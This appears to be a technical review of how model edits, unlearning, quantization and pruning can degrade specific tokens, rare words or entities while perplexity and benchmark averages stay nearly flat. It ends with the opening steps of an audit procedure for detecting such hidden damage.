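Brett's margin-refinement runs could have damaged tokens that hardly appear in their training text, because the runs changed every weight. The frequency audit can't show whether this happened, because it covers only tokens that occur in the evaluation text. The most common tokens fill so many positions in that text that more than half of Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary can't occur there. Shah's experiments include fine-tuning runs of 250 steps, but the results are average losses, which don't separate rare tokens from common ones.

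Many single-fact edits change weights in the middle of the model and leave the output rows unchanged, so they can damage missing tokens only through the hidden state h. If an edit changes h by Δh, the logit of token i changes by w_i · Δh, even if the token is unrelated to the edited fact. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) switched off individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models and found that predictions of rare tokens depend unusually heavily on 15 to 20 of them. An edit that disturbed those neurons might hurt rare tokens most, but Liu did not test any edits.

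Changing only a few input rows can badly damage a model's predictions of rare tokens, even without long training. Liu, Sun and colleagues tried repairing near-zero rows by replacing them with an average row. When they then trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu, its perplexity was 15.96, practically the same as the best method's 15.94. In another model, Falcon3-7B, the same replacement raised the loss on rare tokens from 3.8 to 9.8 nats. Because these results come from different models, they don't show a steady average alongside token-level damage in the same model.

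## What do flat scores miss after knowledge edits and unlearning?

After an edit, a model can lose many correct predictions of particular tokens while its benchmark scores hardly change. In the clearest case, an edit to stop OLMo-7B from reciting a memorised passage broke 53 per cent of its correct predictions of the targeted tokens in other texts, yet scores on three benchmarks moved by less than 0.6 points. Only that experiment counts broken predictions of chosen tokens; the others in this section measure the next word after a question, perplexity over whole passages, or scores on answers and tasks. In several of those, the damage is worst on text that resembles the edited material, and perplexity and benchmarks can each miss damage that the other detects.

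### How an edit changes a fact

Locate-then-edit methods find the place where a model recalls a fact and change the weights there. ROME changes one weight matrix. MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, usually five, and can insert thousands of facts at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe the common recipe:

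1. Find the token and the layer that most affect the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, such as "Latvia" in "The capital of Latvia is".
2. Record k, the vector that enters the layer's weight matrix W at that token.
3. Search for an output vector m that would make the model give the new answer.
4. Add to W the change Δ that minimises the sum of |(W + Δ)k − m|² over the edited facts, plus λ times the sum of |Δk_j|² over a large sample of other inputs k_j.

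The second sum protects the model's other knowledge, and a larger λ protects it more strongly. For a single edited fact, and other inputs that point evenly in all directions, the solution is simple enough to show where side effects should appear. The layer's output for some other input k′ shifts by

Δk′ = (k · k′) / (μ + k · k) × (m − Wk),

where μ is a positive number that grows with λ. If μ is small, an input of the same length at 60 degrees to k receives half the shift intended for the edited fact. Only inputs at right angles to k escape completely. Damage should therefore follow similarity, but similarity between the model's internal vectors, which may not match similarity in meaning.

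### How developers score locality

Locality means that an edit leaves other facts unchanged. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one common test, the edited model is prompted for the employer of another person who works at Illinois. It passes if it still assigns a higher probability to the Illinois answer than to the Massachusetts one. Another test compares the model's top tokens with a reference answer, usually under teacher forcing.

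Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the comparison is too easy, because it amounts to a multiple-choice question with two options, and that the reference answer is too rigid, because "MIT" fails when the reference has the full name. Teacher forcing also rewards fluency, since a model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute of Technology" without knowing who works there.

In one test, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset. An AI judge found that only 33 per cent of its answers agreed with the reference. Even on the questions it got right, the model's top tokens matched the complete reference answer just 0.5 per cent of the time. It predicted 40.6 per cent of the reference tokens on those questions, and still predicted 37.6 per cent on the ones it got wrong.

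Their alternative compares the original and edited models' next-token probabilities at the end of the question, without using the reference answer. One measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(probability before editing / probability after editing), weighted by the original probabilities. The other is the share of the original model's k most probable tokens that remain in the edited model's top k. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits from the CounterFact dataset.

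| λ | Comparison test passed | Top choice unchanged | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the usual setting, the comparison score fell by only 1.6 points, but the model's top choice changed on 23 per cent of the prompts.

But a changed top choice isn't necessarily an error. On ZsRE, MEMIT left the top choice unchanged on only 46.0 per cent of prompts, yet accuracy on the reference tokens rose from 38.6 to 43.3 per cent. A plausible reason is that 2,000 question-and-answer edits taught the model to start with the answer instead of a phrase such as "The answer is". The new measures detect change much better than the old ones, but they can't distinguish a regression from an improvement or a rewording. They also cover only the first token of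 the answer, so they would miss damage to later tokens in a name.

Liu, Xu and colleagues validate their measures partly by how closely they track the size of Δk_j, but a close match is unsurprising because that size also measures change. A better argument for the new measures is that they rank ten editing methods similarly on the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the old measures.

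### A nearly flat perplexity

MEMIT can have little effect on perplexity. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,000 false facts into GPT-2 XL at once, and its perplexity on 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text rose only from 17.80 to 17.90. The edits worked, as the model kept its original top choice on the edited facts just 14.4 per cent of the time. This change was intended, so it isn't evidence of side effects.

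The perplexity result is good evidence that the edits did no broad harm to ordinary text, but it doesn't show how the small increase in loss was distributed across tokens. A rise in perplexity from 17.80 to 17.90 is 0.0056 nats per token, or about 390 nats over the whole sample. That total could come from a negligible increase at every position or from a tenfold drop in probability at 170 positions.

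The result also depends on the model and the method. With MEMIT, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.43 to 7.66, while the perplexity of the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 rose 14 per cent, from 9.46 to 10.78. ROME did far more damage to GPT-2 XL, raising its perplexity to an average of 44.51 even though each edited copy contained only one new fact.

### Prompts that share words with the edit

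Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether an edit's side effects depend on how closely a prompt's wording resembles the edit's. They used AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT but designed to protect unrelated knowledge more strictly, and wrote two kinds of prompt about subjects the edit should not affect. If the edit concerned "The capital of Latvia is", a similarly worded prompt would be "The capital of Peru is", and a differently worded one might be "Peru has its seat of government in".

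The model's top choice changed on 56.6 per cent of the look-alike prompts and 49.3 per cent of the dissimilar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that moved between tokens was 0.56 for the look-alikes and 0.49 for the dissimilar prompts. Answers that edits had inserted for the same kind of question appeared among the top 50 tokens on 8.5 per cent of the look-alikes and 4.3 per cent of the dissimilar prompts.

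These differences are all in the same direction, but shared wording accounts for only about seven points of a change that affected half the prompts. Both kinds of prompt ask the same sort of question as the edit, so the comparison isolates the effect of wording and doesn't show what happened to unrelated topics. Like top-choice overlap, the comparison measures change in a single next word, not correctness.

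Edits also seem to attach the new answer to the subject's name more than to the statement as a whole. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The edited models also gave "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". All nine methods they tried failed on negated prompts in all four datasets. Models taught that her language is *not* English also gave "English" with or without the "not". Standard editing tests contain no negated prompts, so a method can score highly on them and still have this fault.

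### Suppressed tokens in other texts

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about tokens. Its method stops a model from reciting a memorised passage. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Some earlier methods silence a neuron, but Output Vector Editing keeps it and alters its vector to lower the score of one chosen token, while changing other tokens' scores as little as possible. The altered vector also applies in any other text that activates the neuron.

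Hakimi and colleagues edited OLMo-7B separately for each of 634 passages that it could continue from memory, making at most 5 or 20 vector changes per passage. The method skips punctuation and function words when it chooses tokens to suppress. To measure side effects, they collected other sentences containing the targeted tokens, kept the positions where the original model predicted those tokens correctly, and counted how many of these positions the edited model got wrong. They used the same test set, fixed in advance, for every method, so it includes tokens that other methods targeted. The table includes one other method, REVS, which makes about 376 changes per passage.

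| Result | 5 changes | 20 changes | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages still recoverable | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct predictions of targeted tokens broken | 19.3% | 53.3% | 4.1% |
| Change on HellaSwag (points) | −0.17 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| Change on ARC-Challenge (points) | −0.34 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Change on factual questions (points) | +0.02 | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Rise in loss on WikiText (nats) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

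Chance can't explain the broken predictions. When Hakimi and colleagues made the same number of changes as in the first column, but to randomly chosen neurons, only 0.06 per cent of predictions broke. The test also favoured positions where the original model had been most confident, where predictions should have been the hardest to break.

The count includes only predictions that were correct before the edit, so it can't show gains. Large gains are unlikely, though, because the edit lowers the probability of these tokens. The experiment is strong evidence that benchmark scores can stay flat while predictions get much worse for a class of tokens chosen before the test. Next-token probabilities in random contexts hardly changed, so the flat scores correctly reflected that each edit had little effect on most text.

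The damage was smaller in the other three models, ranging from 6 per cent in OLMo-1B to 16 per cent in Llama2-7B with up to 20 changes. Benchmarks caught some of the worst cases. REVS broke 12 per cent of the targeted predictions in Llama2-7B and lowered its HellaSwag score by 5.4 points. Hakimi and colleagues also edited OLMo-7B for one passage after another, leaving the earlier edits in place. The version with 5 changes lost an average of 2.2 points on HellaSwag after 50 passages and 14.8 after 100.

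### The same MMLU score after 1,000 edits

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits one after another to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a cautious LoRA setting. The MMLU score was 0.6275 both before and after the edits, but perplexity rose from 9.80 to 28.96. All the MMLU scores in the paper are multiples of 1/400, so the test probably had 400 questions and the model got 251 right each time, though not necessarily the same 251.

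Anand's main test asks whether the edited model can still judge evidence. It uses 174 facts about subjects that appear in none of the edits. The model reads a question together with a passage, which may agree with the answer it remembers, update that answer truthfully or contradict it falsely. Anand then calculates

ln P(alternative answer) − ln P(remembered answer).

A value far from zero means the model strongly prefers one answer. If its strongest preferences are also its most reliable, a developer can use selective prediction, which lets the model answer only when it is confident. To score this, Anand ranks the decisions by confidence, calculates the error rate at every possible cut-off and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a higher score is worse.

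| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in selective-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise, same size as the edits | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 LoRA edits | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

The LoRA edits did about 20 times as much harm as random noise of the same size. That ratio overstates the evidence for hidden harm, because the noise barely changed perplexity, while the edits nearly tripled it. Stronger noise that raised perplexity almost as much as the edits caused 0.088 of harm, not much less than the edits did, but it also sharply lowered the MMLU score. Some of the harm from the LoRA edits may therefore be part of a general decline that was already visible in perplexity.

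MEMIT is better evidence that flat scores can miss harm. It did nearly as much harm while raising perplexity only slightly and losing about nine MMLU questions, whereas the strongest noise did less harm but lowered the MMLU score far more. The problem also appeared in a more realistic test, where the model answered from retrieved documents, two of them misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent to 45.4 per cent after the MEMIT edits and to 47.1 per cent after the LoRA edits. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the harm from LoRA varied more than threefold with the order of the edits, so its size there is uncertain.

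In the worst cases, MMLU detected damage that locality tests missed. Three of the five method-model combinations Anand tested, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, fell to about chance on MMLU, even though every edit registered as successful and locality looked normal. All of these tests score answers, so they don't show which tokens in running text got worse.

### Flat perplexity, failing reasoning

After the LoRA edits, perplexity showed damage that MMLU did not. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They took the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to, split them into directions ordered by strength, and deleted the strongest 1 per cent in selected layers. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on WikiText by only 0.10, but its GSM8K score fell by 25.1 points, from 57.8 to 32.7 per cent, and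 its scores on four other reasoning benchmarks fell by 14 to 24 points. Random changes of matched size lowered the GSM8K score by only 2.6 points. In Qwen2.5-14B, deleting the strongest directions lowered the average of five reasoning benchmarks by 27.4 points, from 66.2 to 38.8.

One likely reason is that few tokens in an encyclopedia article depend on keeping track of which number belongs to which person. Shihab and colleagues found that the edited models more often attached a value to the wrong thing, which can make a maths answer wrong.

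Errors also build up in a long answer. If a problem takes ten steps that must all be right, and each step independently succeeds 94.7 per cent of the time, the model solves 58 per cent of such problems. At 89.4 per cent per step, it solves 33 per cent. A loss of about five points per step could therefore explain a drop like the one on GSM8K. Perplexity doesn't measure this build-up because it is computed with teacher forcing.

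The choice of benchmark also matters, because WinoGrande fell by only 1.9 points after the surgery. A developer who relied on it and on perplexity would have seen little wrong. The surgery was deliberately destructive, with no attempt to preserve behaviour, so it shows that perplexity can miss severe damage but doesn't suggest that ordinary edits do this much harm.

### Unlearning and neighbouring topics

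Unlearning starts from a forget set, the texts or facts that a model should no longer know. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads beyond this set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and tried three unlearning methods on two models. The harshest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to have a higher loss on the forget set. The table shows its effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with accuracy measured by multiple-choice questions about the same passages.

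| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Passages on other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Damage decreased with distance from the forget set but extended to other topics. There, the model typically gave each correct token only 43 per cent of its former probability, yet multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 3 points. This looks like the pattern Wen and colleagues found after pruning, where models could still choose correct answers that they no longer wrote.

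The two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity by only 5 to 65 per cent on average on the forget set, and by less elsewhere. They damaged the model much less but also removed less of what it was supposed to forget.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. Their target was the leakage from the forget set to some other set of passages:

leakage = ln(perplexity ratio on the other set) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

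A leakage of 0 means no side effects, and 1 means the other set was affected as badly as the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to a leakage of about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics.

They trained standard regression models to predict leakage from 80 features of the texts, none of which required running the unlearning. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best regression explained 82 per cent of the variation in leakage on topics it hadn't trained on, and 71 per cent on a final topic they had set aside. The most useful features compared the two sets, measuring the distance between their average embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), the similarity of their texts, and how their lengths and vocabularies differed. Features of either set alone were less useful.

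A developer could use such predictions to reject a risky forget set early. But all the passages came from Wikipedia, and the length features may partly reflect how perplexity behaves on short texts rather than a link between the topics. Perplexity over whole passages also doesn't identify the tokens responsible.

### Damage that frequency groups would miss

In these studies, damage was often worst on the suppressed tokens, on prompts that reused the edit's wording, and on passages about the same topic. An audit that groups tokens by frequency mixes these cases with unrelated text. Suppose one frequency group contains 2,000 tokens that each occur 20 times, and the original model is right at 40 per cent of those 40,000 positions. If an edit breaks half of the correct predictions for five of these tokens, the group loses 20 correct predictions and its accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points.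 If another 1,000 predictions flip elsewhere in the group, half in each direction, the group's z-score is only 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the five tokens alone.

An audit can avoid this by adding groups based on the edit itself, such as the tokens it suppresses, sentences that mention its subject, and passages on its topic. It also needs text unrelated to the edit, because these groups wouldn't catch everything. When Anand tested facts that shared neither a subject nor a type of relation with the edits, the harm was no smaller (0.118, against 0.107 in the main test). Gradient ascent also more than doubled perplexity on distant topics.

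Hakimi and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which token to suppress, which gives a rough indication of whether rare tokens are the most exposed. Edits that targeted the rarest eligible token in a passage broke 0.9 per cent of the correct predictions in their test, compared with 10.7 per cent for edits that targeted the token easiest to suppress. The rare-token edits did less damage largely because they hardly worked. They left 81 per cent of the passages recoverable, compared with 50 per cent for the other edits.

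## Do rare words and little-known entities always lose most?

Rare words and little-known entities do not always lose most. In three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy usually fell more on questions about famous people and places than on questions about obscure ones, even as a proportion of the original accuracy. Heavily compressed small models, however, get worse at rare words faster than at common ones.

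Both results come from compression, where researchers have the best measurements on this question. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights or larger parts of the network. The results show which knowledge is easily lost, but neither method is a targeted edit, and an edit aimed at one fact may damage different knowledge.

The concern goes back to 2019, when Hooker and colleagues found that compressed vision models could match the originals' overall accuracy but behave very differently from them on a small, under-represented set of examples. Rare words seem like the obvious counterpart in language.

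### Rare words in small models

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 quantized models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, on 429 rare English words such as "dirge" and "pusillanimous". The typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of text. The harshest setting stored the models at about 2.6 bits per weight. Each model had to write three sentences containing each word and, separately, define it. A program checked the definitions against a list of accepted synonyms. It rejected many correct paraphrases, but the drops in correct definitions were nearly the same size when two AI judges graded every definition.

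The table gives results at 2.6 bits for some of the smaller models. The last two columns show the change as a percentage of the original score. The common words come from a separate list of 100.

| Model | Wrote the rare word | Defined the rare word | Change, rare definitions | Change, common definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | 93% → 85% | 69% → 40% | −42% | +4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% | −44% | −12% |
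| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% | −49% | −8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% | −61% | −30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% | −67% | −37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% | −14% | +4% |

After compression, all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20 and 67 per cent of their definitions, including one that Singh and colleagues could test only at 3 bits. Most still wrote the words nearly as often as before. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word but also wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". It got 179 definitions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 21 changed from wrong to right, which gives a z of about 11 in the flip test.

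The contrast between writing a sentence with a rare word and defining the word is less informative than it looks. The prompt supplied the word, so the model only had to copy it, and the program didn't check whether the sentence made sense. A damaged model might still manage to copy a word long after it has lost the ability to do harder tasks.

The common words are a better comparison because the task is the same. Rare words lost more than common words in all eight small models, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Within the rare list, losses were also greater for rarer words. Among the words that Granite-4.0-H-1B had defined correctly before compression, it lost 57 per cent of the rarest third and 37 per cent of the least rare third. This pattern was statistically significant in six of the seven small models tested at 2.6 bits.

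That gradient may be somewhat exaggerated. Some correct definitions are lucky or borderline, and if this is more common for the rarest words, the models will lose those definitions more often after any disturbance. When Singh and colleagues included the words the models had originally got wrong, only two of the seven gradients were significant. They reply that a model can't lose a definition it never got right, which is fair, but the steepness of the gradient remains uncertain.

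The losses also don't seem to depend on vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary should split fewer rare words, but across the 23 models that still worked at 2.6 bits, vocabulary size had almost no correlation with how well definitions survived (0.12, compared with 0.72 for parameter count). This supports auditing rare words and rare tokens separately, although Singh and colleagues compared whole vocabularies, not how each word was split.

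Larger models mostly kept their definitions. Of the 19 with more than 2 billion parameters, 15 lost at most 14 per cent, Phi-4-mini lost 43 per cent, and the other three produced almost nothing usable. The loss also depended on how the compressed file was prepared. Two 2.6-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B from different providers lost 61 and 44 per cent.

### Similar perplexity, very different losses

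At 2.6 bits, perplexity on WikiText rose by 44.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 47.6 per cent for Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Qwen lost 3.6 per cent of its rare-word definitions while Granite lost 43.6 per cent. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have judged the two models about equally damaged.

Perplexity was still useful for roughly ranking the compressed models by damage. Across the nine models for which Singh and colleagues measured it, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was 0.96. But perplexity was a poor guide to how many definitions each model had lost.

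These cases also don't show a flat average hiding a regression, because a rise of 45 per cent is easy to notice. Most of the hidden damage also disappears under gentler compression. At the common 4-bit setting called Q4_K_M, none of the 24 models with at least a billion parameters lost a significant share of its definitions. Two of the three smaller models did, losing 8 and 12.5 per cent, and the second provider's version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 5 per cent.

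### Where well-known entities lost more

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied entities instead of words. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with 11 methods at various strengths, producing 105 models, and tested each on two question sets. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, which they sorted into thirds by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Head-to-Tail has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general topics, with popularity based on signals such as ratings and page traffic.

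The original models were much better on famous subjects. On PopQA, Llama's accuracy was about 30 points higher for the most popular third of subjects than for the other two thirds. To account for this, Wu and colleagues calculated retention, which is accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before. They also counted the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Result | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
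|---|---|---|
| Little-known entities had higher retention than well-known ones | 104 of 105 | 82 of 105 |
| Well-known entities had a larger share of correct answers turn wrong | 93 of 105 | 48 of 105 |

On PopQA, compression usually erased well-known facts before obscure ones. On Head-to-Tail, the order depends on which measure we use. The 105 models come from three originals and answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. Some were so badly damaged that they answered almost nothing correctly.

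The size of the difference depended on the method. With three standard 4-bit methods, retention for every PopQA group stayed within 5.3 points of the model's overall retention. When Wu and colleagues pruned half the weights in a regular pattern, retention was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure for little-known entities and 4 to 14 points below it for well-known ones. Losses also didn't always rise steadily with popularity. After they removed 5 per cent of Llama's layers, it lost 19 per cent of its correct answers about the least popular third of entities, and 38 to 40 per cent for both the middle and most popular thirds.

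Even mild compression changed many answers. Llama lost 22 per cent of its correct PopQA answers when compressed with GPTQ, a 4-bit method, while its perplexity rose from 7.1 to 8.4.

### Absolute and proportional loss

The answer depends partly on what "lose most" means. Suppose a model correctly answers 50 per cent of questions about well-known entities and 20 per cent of those about little-known ones. The table compares a loss in the first group with two possible losses in the second. The last column uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

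| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Odds after ÷ odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Little-known, mild loss | 20% | 18% | 2 | 10% | 0.88 |
| Little-known, heavier loss | 20% | 14% | 6 | 30% | 0.65 |

With the mild loss, the well-known group has lost more by every measure. With the heavier loss, that group has lost more points but a smaller share of its accuracy, and the odds have changed by nearly the same factor in both groups. Which group lost more can therefore depend on both the size of the loss and the measure used.

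Whether losses are measured in points or as a share of starting accuracy doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 37 points on rare words. Its 12 per cent drop on common words can't be more than 12 points, so rare words lost more on both measures. The same holds for the other small models in the first table. On PopQA, well-known entities started with higher accuracy and usually lost a larger share of it, so in those cases they lost more points too. The choice of measure matters more for the 23 Head-to-Tail results where little-known entities did not have higher retention, because well-known entities could still have lost more points there.

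Retention can also mislead because new correct answers make up for lost ones. Suppose each group has 1,000 questions, and the original model gets 460 right about well-known entities and 160 about little-known ones. Compression makes half of the correct answers in each group wrong, but 3 per cent of the wrong answers become right by luck. That adds about 16 correct answers to the first group and 25 to the second. Retention is then 53 per cent for well-known entities and 66 per cent for little-known ones, even though both groups lost the same proportion of their original correct answers.

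Something like this probably happened on Head-to-Tail. Little-known entities had higher retention than well-known ones in 82 models, but well-known entities had the higher rate of broken answers in only 48. So in about a third of the models, little-known entities must have had higher retention because compression turned some wrong answers into right ones. Lucky gains can't explain the PopQA results in the same way, because there the group with lower retention usually also had the higher rate of broken answers.

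### Guessing and floors

Guessing could still affect PopQA scores. A model with no information about a village called Nowa Wieś may guess from the name that it is in Poland. If a model often answers questions about little-known entities this way, it would still get many of them right after compression, because those answers never depended on stored facts about the entity. Wu and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains any accepted answer, and they don't separate the answers that a model could guess. Asking the same questions about invented villages with similar names would show how often guessing works.

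In multiple-choice tests the effect of guessing is easier to estimate. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, compared two of them in more than 35 versions of six models. C-Eval tests broad academic knowledge, and RoleEval tests knowledge about particular people and characters, which they treat as long-tail knowledge. They found that models usually retained less of the RoleEval score, especially after pruning. With four options, though, a model that has forgotten everything still scores about 25 per cent. A fairer measure of what survives is

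(accuracy after − 25) / (accuracy before − 25).

The table applies this to three of their results on the Chinese version of RoleEval. "2:4 pruning" means deleting two of every four weights.

| Model | C-Eval | RoleEval | Retention (C-Eval / RoleEval) | Retention above chance (C-Eval / RoleEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 79.3% → 77.9% | 52.5% → 48.3% | 98% / 92% | 97% / 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 2:4 pruning | 83.0% → 50.6% | 60.5% → 29.9% | 61% / 49% | 44% / 14% |
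| Llama-3.1-8B, 2:4 pruning | 53.2% → 30.2% | 39.5% → 26.9% | 57% / 68% | 18% / 13% |

After subtracting the score expected from guessing, Llama kept 13 per cent of its RoleEval score and 18 per cent of its C-Eval score, a difference too small to show which test lost more. Its raw scores in the last row look like an exception because it kept a larger share on RoleEval, but guessing would account for most of that RoleEval score. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same subtraction makes the gap between the tests much wider.

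This is decent evidence that knowledge about particular people and characters is more fragile than exam knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fame, because Ning and colleagues don't sort the RoleEval questions by how well known their subjects are. A detailed question about a celebrity and an easy one about a minor character would count the same.

### Why the studies point in different directions

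Word frequency differs from entity popularity. Singh and colleagues counted how often words occur in text, while the PopQA groups reflect how often people look up a page. A famous scientist can have a surname that hardly occurs outside articles about them. The tasks also differ, because defining a word requires knowing its general meaning, while answering a PopQA question requires one attribute, such as a country or an occupation, from a fairly small set of likely answers.

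Singh and colleagues offer both this difference and model size as reasons why the findings don't conflict. Their strongest results do come from much smaller models than those Wu and colleagues tested. Size can reconcile the findings, but it doesn't show that rare words and obscure entities would behave alike in models of the same size. Both studies include Gemma-2-9B, but at 2.6 bits it lost so few definitions that there was little loss to compare between rare and common words. These studies didn't test famous and obscure entities in a 1-billion-parameter model, or rare words after the pruning that hurt famous entities most.

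Margins might explain both patterns. Singh and colleagues point out that quantization mostly flipped answers with small margins in the work of Dutta and colleagues. A small model may predict a rare word by only a small margin, so a small disturbance would be enough to lose it. An obscure entity's country may be easy to guess and so have a large margin, whereas a famous person's exact birthplace requires recall. Neither study measured margins, so this remains a hypothesis.

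It isn't safe to assume that targeted edits harm the rarest items most. Brett's clearest loss was a net 219 entity-like tokens in the fine-tuned sample, but this doesn't settle the question because the spelling rule doesn't separate famous names from obscure ones.

### A model that picks the wrong name

Pruning can also damage a model's ability to track names within a sentence, even when the names are common. For example, the next word after "When Anna and Peter arrived, Peter gave the keys to" should be "Anna". Researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text.

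In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed either attention heads or neurons and tested the model on 300 sentences of this type. The gap in the table is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, so a negative gap means the model gives the wrong name the higher logit. They measured perplexity on simple children's stories.

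| Removed | Perplexity | Correct name preferred | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 94.8% | +2.94 |
| 30% of neurons, chosen by weight size | 74.6 | 17.7% | −2.48 |
| 30% of attention heads, chosen at random | 140.1 | 36.4% | −0.71 |
| 70% of neurons, chosen by weight size | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.69 |

The second model in the table is less damaged than the third as measured by perplexity, but it is much worse at tracking names. All 26 heads in the circuit were still in place, so a check for the circuit's presence would have found nothing wrong, but the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output now favoured the other name.

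Both models are clearly broken. A perplexity of 75 instead of 11.5 would stop anyone from using the model, so the average does reveal the damage here, and only the ranking is misleading. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also describe the removed neurons inconsistently, as having the smallest weights in their methods and the largest in their explanation. The measured reversal doesn't depend on that explanation, but we still have no reliable account of its cause.

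The last row shows the floor problem again. With 70 per cent of the neurons removed, perplexity is extremely high, but the model picks the right name more often than it did with 30 per cent removed. Its accuracy has risen only because its choices are now closer to random, and choosing at random between two names would score 50 per cent.

### Changes inside the model

A model's internal workings can shift while perplexity improves. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same text, applied the same autoencoder to both, and correlated each feature's activity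 between the two models. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits, the model's perplexity fell by 5.6 per cent, but 18.7 per cent of the active features did not survive. At 6 bits, only 51.3 per cent of the features survived. Perplexity rose by 4 per cent in the main 6-bit test, but improved when Duan gave the model more context.

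This result comes closest in this section to an average that improves while something it hides gets worse, but "worse" may be too strong. None of the features at 7 or 6 bits fell below a correlation of 0.5, so they were blurred but not lost, and the test doesn't show that any prediction suffered. The better perplexity may also be partly accidental, since the gentler rounding to 8 bits made perplexity 2.6 per cent worse.

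Rarely active features were no more vulnerable than common ones once Duan allowed for activation strength. A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. At 6 bits, 92 per cent of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5 per cent in the bottom quarter. Duan cites an earlier pruning study in which rarely active features survived better than frequently active ones.

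## How can an audit tell real damage from noise?

An audit can tell damage from noise by scoring three models on the same text: the original, the edited model, and a copy that has had a sham edit, meaning a change of the same size with no useful purpose. If a class of tokens gets worse only in the edited model, and gets worse again in fresh documents, the damage is probably real. A full audit has ten steps:

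1. Collect text that played no part in the edit, from several sources.
2. Score the original and edited models on exactly the same preceding tokens.
3. At every position, save the loss, the rank of the actual next token, and the top few tokens with their logits.
4. Count frequencies in a large reference corpus instead of in the test text.
5. Mark names as whole spans before the tokeniser splits them.
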